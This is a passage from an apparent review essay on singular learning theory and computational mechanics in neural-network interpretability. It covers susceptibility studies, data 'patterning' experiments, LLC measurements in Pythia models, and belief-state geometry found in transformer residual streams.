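Here φ is the rise in overall loss from varying one component's weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the overall loss. A large χ, positive or negative, means the component is closely involved in predicting that token.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They found 510 clusters of tokens to which the model responds in similar ways. Opening brackets in function calls belong to a different cluster from those that introduce multiple-choice options. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model, so two quite different methods recover some of the same structure. The tokens in the 14M model's clusters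 also stayed grouped in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but a fresh search of larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The researchers suspect that sampling becomes harder and noisier as models grow.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) run the calculation backwards. If a small change in the data, dh, changes the internal measurements by dμ = χ dh, one can choose the desired dμ and solve for the smallest dh that should produce it. They tried this on the three-million-parameter language model by giving the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit a weight of zero, one, two or four in the training loss, and trained four models at each setting. At zero, induction heads almost never formed. At two and four they formed earlier than usual, and at four the models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The direction of this result is unsurprising,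 since many of the tokens belonged to repeated sequences, and someone could have chosen similar tokens without SLT.

The second experiment is harder to explain away. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data omitted strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Most learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted type of string was 31%.

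SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the solution with the lower λ when two are equally accurate. The researchers used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise λ more for one solution than for the other, generated more of them, and trained 100 networks on each new dataset. Adding strings that were almost nested raised λ for the nesting solution, and all 100 networks learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of the two brackets was expected to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both solutions, more so for nesting, and average accuracy rose to 49.7%. Accuracy still moved in the predicted direction, but not through the intended mechanism. Both rules gave the same answer for every added string, so the researchers changed how the networks generalised without showing them any example that distinguished the rules.

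In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Such models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted the training data of a model with nine billion weights to improve its accuracy where the correct answer was the plainer one. Accuracy on these cases rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but it fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the correct answer was the more elaborate one. The method had clearly shifted the bias, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. These results come from the benchmark the researchers had used to set the target. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

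This reward model appears to be the largest network anyone has measured this way. The researchers also used the data weights from this model to retrain a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model's bias fell too, but they did not measure its susceptibilities.

### Do the measurements track circuits in a larger model?

Ji and colleagues, who work outside Murfet's group, compared the geometry of the loss with a circuit they had identified independently. Using interventions alone, they found 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components that together close brackets. They then measured the loss landscape around every component at all 154 published checkpoints.

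At the end of training, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement). On brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in the steepness of the loss around a component tended to coincide with changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation was almost as high (0.50) when the researchers replaced each component's importance with the median for all components, so most of it reflected a trend across the whole model.

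They also counted the directions in which the loss constrains a component's weights, which is closer to what the LLC measures. This count was more specific to each component, but it barely tracked the growing importance of components in the circuit (0.09, compared with 0.47 for the rest). As the circuit developed, its components mattered more in directions that the loss already constrained, so the loss grew steeper but the count did not rise. The study covers one model and one artificial task, but if the finding holds more widely, a rise in the LLC would be an unreliable warning of a dangerous circuit.

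### The four ways of failing

In 2023, Hoogland and colleagues warned that phase transitions might be too infrequent, too frequent, too large or too isolated for the programme to work.

Transitions would be too infrequent for developmental interpretability if large structures such as induction heads formed in them but networks acquired almost everything else gradually. The experiments have not ruled this out. Dividing a whole training run into stages cannot show how much of the structure formed suddenly, and the researchers who did this expect only "macroscopic" changes to appear in the LLC curve. Pythia-1B learned to close brackets gradually and only in part. Gordon and colleagues studied finished models, so it remains open whether their 510 clusters appeared abruptly.

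The opposite problem would be transitions so frequent that nobody could pick out the important ones. The small language model had only five stages, and the curves for its 16 heads fell into a few types, so the researchers could keep track of them. Nobody has tested whether this holds in large models. Ji and colleagues followed every component of Pythia-1B through training, but they compared trends without dividing them into transitions.

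If transitions were too large, each would involve most of the network, and researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. The best evidence against this also comes from the small language model, where the induction circuit consisted of four main heads and refined LLCs traced the multigram circuit to particular heads. But the separation is not clean even in that model. Wang and Murfet note that the susceptibility pattern they used for induction reflects a balance between the circuit and the other heads, which oppose it. In Pythia-1B, the trend across the whole model makes local changes even harder to isolate.

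Transitions would be too isolated if researchers could understand each new structure but not combine them into an account of the finished network. Some findings do link changes during training, which is encouraging. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together a stage before their characteristic attention patterns appeared, and the first-layer multigram heads changed their role as the second layer developed. But none of these studies combines the stages into a quantitative account of a finished network. Whether transitions are too isolated therefore remains largely untested, and so does the aim set out in the 2023 post of reading a network's program from its history.

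The group now focuses less on phase transitions, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists them among the field's main questions. The 2024 experiments divided training into stages that could be gradual, and the 2026 papers are mostly about how networks respond to changes in their data. The newer work is closer to what Kosoy wanted, because the bracket experiment is directly about generalisation.

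### Does SLT explain the results?

Kosoy's review also identified two gaps in the theory. First, it lacks a link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which takes far too much computation to carry out. Kosoy suggested extending SLT to SGD or to another practical algorithm, perhaps one that approaches Bayesian inference if it runs for long enough. Second, the theory lacks an account of what makes neural architectures special among all the models to which SLT applies. Kosoy thought SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if both gaps were filled.

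By September 2025, neither Gietelink Oldenziel nor his co-authors on the post had replied to the review in that discussion. Wang and Murfet address the first gap in a footnote to the patterning paper, where they call the correspondence between SGD and the Bayesian posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They present their results as further evidence for it, since they used Bayesian calculations to derive changes to the data, and those changes had the predicted effects on networks trained by SGD. That is reasonable evidence for small networks, but it doesn't show when the correspondence should fail. The experiments don't address the second gap, where Skalse's criticism was strongest.

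Vaintrob admires the experiments but disputes the explanation. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that a network with very many weights might need an exponentially large amount of data to approach the limit in which SLT's formulas are exact. The exact λ is also sensitive to tiny terms in the loss. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an exact λ of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. With an nβ of 30, the estimate would be almost exactly 1/4, and it would not approach 1/2 until nβ was far above 100 million. The estimate usefully describes the landscape at the scale the algorithm explores, but it is not the λ in SLT's theorems.

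Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks SLT fails. In networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), mean field theory makes accurate predictions, and the main term in the free energy comes from the statistical distribution of weights across many neurons. That term need not be a rational number, whereas SLT's λ must be. The second case is approximating a large matrix with the product of two smaller ones. SLT works well there if the matrix's components are either clearly important or exactly zero. But in real networks their importance tends to decline gradually, and Vaintrob says SLT then gets even the rough form of the answer wrong. He leaves much of the mathematics for a later post.

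Ji and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in Pythia-1B, with no gap between steep and flat directions. As they made the measurement more sensitive, the number of constrained directions therefore kept growing, and the estimate did not settle on a single λ. Where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same, ordinary curvature also accounted for almost all of the estimate, and at one setting the correction was only 0.03%. In Hoogland and colleagues' number-pair network, however, the LLC showed clear stage boundaries that standard measures of curvature missed. Curvature may therefore be an adequate substitute for the LLC only in some settings.

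Vaintrob would rather call this research a thermodynamic interpretation of machine learning, and he thinks SLT researchers are already moving in that direction. The susceptibility papers support his reading, since their covariance formula comes from statistical physics and does not require singularities. Their success is therefore good evidence for studying how networks respond to small changes, but only weak evidence for SLT. The bracket experiment is stronger evidence for SLT because it relies on the theory's prediction that the solution with lower λ is favored among equally accurate ones.

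## What does computational mechanics predict about a network's internals?

Computational mechanics describes what a predictor of any design must store about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Unlike SLT, it starts from the task and leaves training aside. The theory comes from physics. Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, traces it to attempts in the 1970s and early 1980s to find the mechanism behind weak turbulence in fluids.

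A predictor with limited memory should treat two histories as the same if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The physicist Paul Riechers explained this rule to Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. He and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex, a research organisation that applies computational mechanics to neural networks.

Riechers also cited a 2001 result by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that a predictor must keep everything relevant to the whole future to guess each next token as well as possible. A distinction that is irrelevant to the next token may matter ten tokens later, and a predictor that has dropped it will then do worse. This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry a single running memory forward. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens when it needs them, so experiments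 must determine whether it stores the same information.

### An ode to information theory

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote about computational mechanics before anyone had tested it on transformers. In *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai (2022) called Crutchfield's framework "one of the most theoretically sound and promising approaches" to understanding transformers, and to interpretability more generally. They imagined a million measurements from a source that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip.

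They argued that two standard measures misdescribe this source. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the exact string. That program has to list about 333,000 coin flips, so nearly all of the measured complexity is noise. Shannon entropy, when calculated from the overall frequencies of 0 and 1, is the same as for pure coin flips, so it doesn't capture the pattern.

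Adam Scherlis objected in the comments that nobody who knows information theory would stop at overall frequencies. The usual method scores predictions of each bit given the bits before it, which is also how developers train language models. That measure correctly gives the source one bit of uncertainty in every three symbols. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that Shai had wanted more academic caveats, but that he himself had insisted on a short and snappy post and might have overshot. In the same reply, he called the planned series an ode to information theory, and an edit to the post added that description.

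Scherlis was right about the measures, but his score measures only how much uncertainty remains. Computational mechanics also describes what a predictor has to keep track of to get the uncertainty that low.

### A worked example

The same source has a hidden state, its position in the cycle, which an observer has to infer from the output. Such a source, whose hidden states change and emit symbols according to fixed probabilities, is a hidden Markov model. The observer's belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states.

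Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The 0-emitting state cannot have produced it. The 1-emitting state always produces a 1, so it keeps its 1/3, while the random-bit state does so half the time and keeps 1/6. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 2/3 and 1/3. The source has also moved on one step, so the observer now gives 2/3 to the random-bit state and 1/3 to the 0-emitting state. A second 1 rules out the 0-emitting state, so the source must have just emitted its random bit, and the observer is certain that a 0 comes next.

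| Seen so far | 0-emitting state | 1-emitting state | Random-bit state | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In general, if η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities that each state emits the symbol x and moves to each other state, the new belief is

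η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The source has three states, but the observer can pass through seven different beliefs, so predicting is more complicated than generating, even for someone who knows exactly how the source works. The last two rows of the table give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after it. That second symbol is certain to be 0 after 0 then 1, but has a one-in-four chance of being 0 after 1 then 0.

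An observer's belief about three possible states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With four states the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex. The belief state geometry is the pattern formed by all the beliefs an observer can reach. Researchers can calculate it from the source alone, before they train or examine a network.

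### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for this geometry, and later work on transformers and belief states builds on their paper. Gietelink Oldenziel is the fourth of its five authors but did not co-author the follow-up papers discussed below.

Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and it emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, so a token never identifies the state with certainty. An observer with no prior information who sees an A should give the A state a probability of 0.85. Another A raises this to about 0.97, while a B lowers it to about 0.36. Beliefs never settle, so there are infinitely many of them, and they form a fractal in the triangle. Each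 token squeezes the whole set of possible beliefs towards one corner, and repeating this leaves smaller copies of the pattern inside each part.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten tokens. At each position, the model has a list of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. For every possible input, the researchers recorded these numbers as the activations, a, and calculated the correct belief, b. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the best fit of the form b ≈ Wa + c. When projected onto the plane identified by this fit, the activations formed the predicted fractal.

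They checked that the fractal was not an artefact. It was absent at the start of training and sharpened gradually. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

The fractal is the best-known result, but it doesn't show that the network stores more than its next-token prediction. In Mess3, a linear formula converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back, so a network that encoded only those probabilities would produce the same fractal. The claim that networks also store information about later tokens rests on a different data source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between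 the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

This fit worked only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. With 36 beliefs and more than 200 activation values, a linear map can arrange the points in almost any shape, as long as the network represents them differently. The result is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes between pasts with the same next-token odds, but weaker evidence about the geometry.

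### Theory first, then the network

People who look for features search the activations for directions and then work out what each direction means, without an independent list of what should be there. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that the field has no agreed definition of a feature, and that a belief state may involve several features at once. They commit to a particular shape beforehand, so their method can fail in a way that an open-ended search cannot.

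Some sequences have a more compact description if their hidden states follow the mathematics of quantum theory, or of theories more general than quantum theory. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that neural networks' activations matched the geometry of those descriptions and did not match the beliefs of an observer who used a classical approximation. Nothing in the networks is physically quantum. Few people would have looked for such a pattern without computational mechanics.

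The theory does not specify how a network should calculate its beliefs. Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, with each belief depending on the last, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that an attention head can instead start from the belief an observer would have with no information and add a separate correction for each earlier token. For Mess3, the correction for a token n places back should shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the chance of moving to any one of the other states. At x = 0.15, a token's influence should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step back. In one-layer transformers, the attention weights followed this curve and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The sum of corrections gives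 a slightly wrong fractal, which the researchers found after the attention step, and the rest of the layer transforms it into the right one.

Their most convincing test used values of x above one third, where the factor 1 − 3x is negative and a token's influence should change sign with every step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head did predict worse and formed an incomplete geometry. A second head fixed both problems, with the two heads supplying the positive and negative parts. The theory therefore explains why the network needs a particular circuit, which circuit analysis usually does not. However, Piotrowski and colleagues had already noticed how attention decays when they made the assumption behind their formulas, so not all of the results were predictions, and they have no comparable theory of the final bending.

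### Does the network use these beliefs?

A linear map can recover information that plays no part in a network's calculations. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and states that it did not test whether the transformer performs Bayesian updates. It also cites a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require the geometry the paper reports, and its presence in trained networks is an empirical discovery.

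The work on attention was a partial reply, and later researchers tested more directly whether networks use these beliefs by changing them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents, each of which responded to the other's output. Beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the residual stream. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence and left the other belief unchanged, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the altered beliefs. This is strong evidence that the network used the beliefs in this case, but the researchers could not steer predictions this way for every process they tried.

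### From toy sources to language

The sources in the 2024 paper had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The paper acknowledged that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A large model would have to compress it, and the paper left open how.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose in *Transformers learn factored representations* that if the world consists of parts an observer can track separately, a network can store one small belief for each part. They combined five sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of 432 different tokens. Nothing in a token showed which outputs it combined. A joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation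 in the activations, and networks with ample room for the joint belief still tended to use few dimensions.

The researchers then randomised some of the tokens, which links the parts, so keeping a separate belief about each one loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, and later expanded them again when the noise was heavy. Shai and colleagues (2026) expect the pressure to divide the world into parts to be extreme in the largest models, which could not otherwise fit much into their activations. This is plausible, but it depends on language dividing into parts that are nearly independent given the text, which nobody has shown.

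Large language models form belief states for artificial sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Riechers and Shai, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without any further training. Linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with R² values that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99. These values somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because sequences without the long-range structure often gave high values too. Two of the four families of sources provided stronger evidence, because the activations contained more information about the beliefs than even perfect next-token probabilities would.

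When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions shifted towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not cause this shift. But a belief includes the odds for the next token, so those odds alone could explain the result. The researchers changed the rest of the belief separately, but they have not established whether that part affects later predictions. They had also chosen sources that the models could predict well.

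The models in this study had learned from ordinary text, but the text in the experiment still came from a known source. For English, nobody has a small generator from which to calculate the expected geometry. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can represent any set of token sequences. The theory therefore applies to language in principle, but researchers can't work out what shape to look for from an infinite model that nobody can write down. Shai and colleagues concede that they would need new methods where they cannot compute the beliefs.

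The 2026 paper on separate beliefs calls for tools that can find the relevant parts of the residual stream when the source is unknown. Researchers would then start from the activations, much as people who look for features do. From the theory, they would still know to look for shapes that span several dimensions, in which nearby points stand for similar futures, but they would no longer know which shapes to expect.
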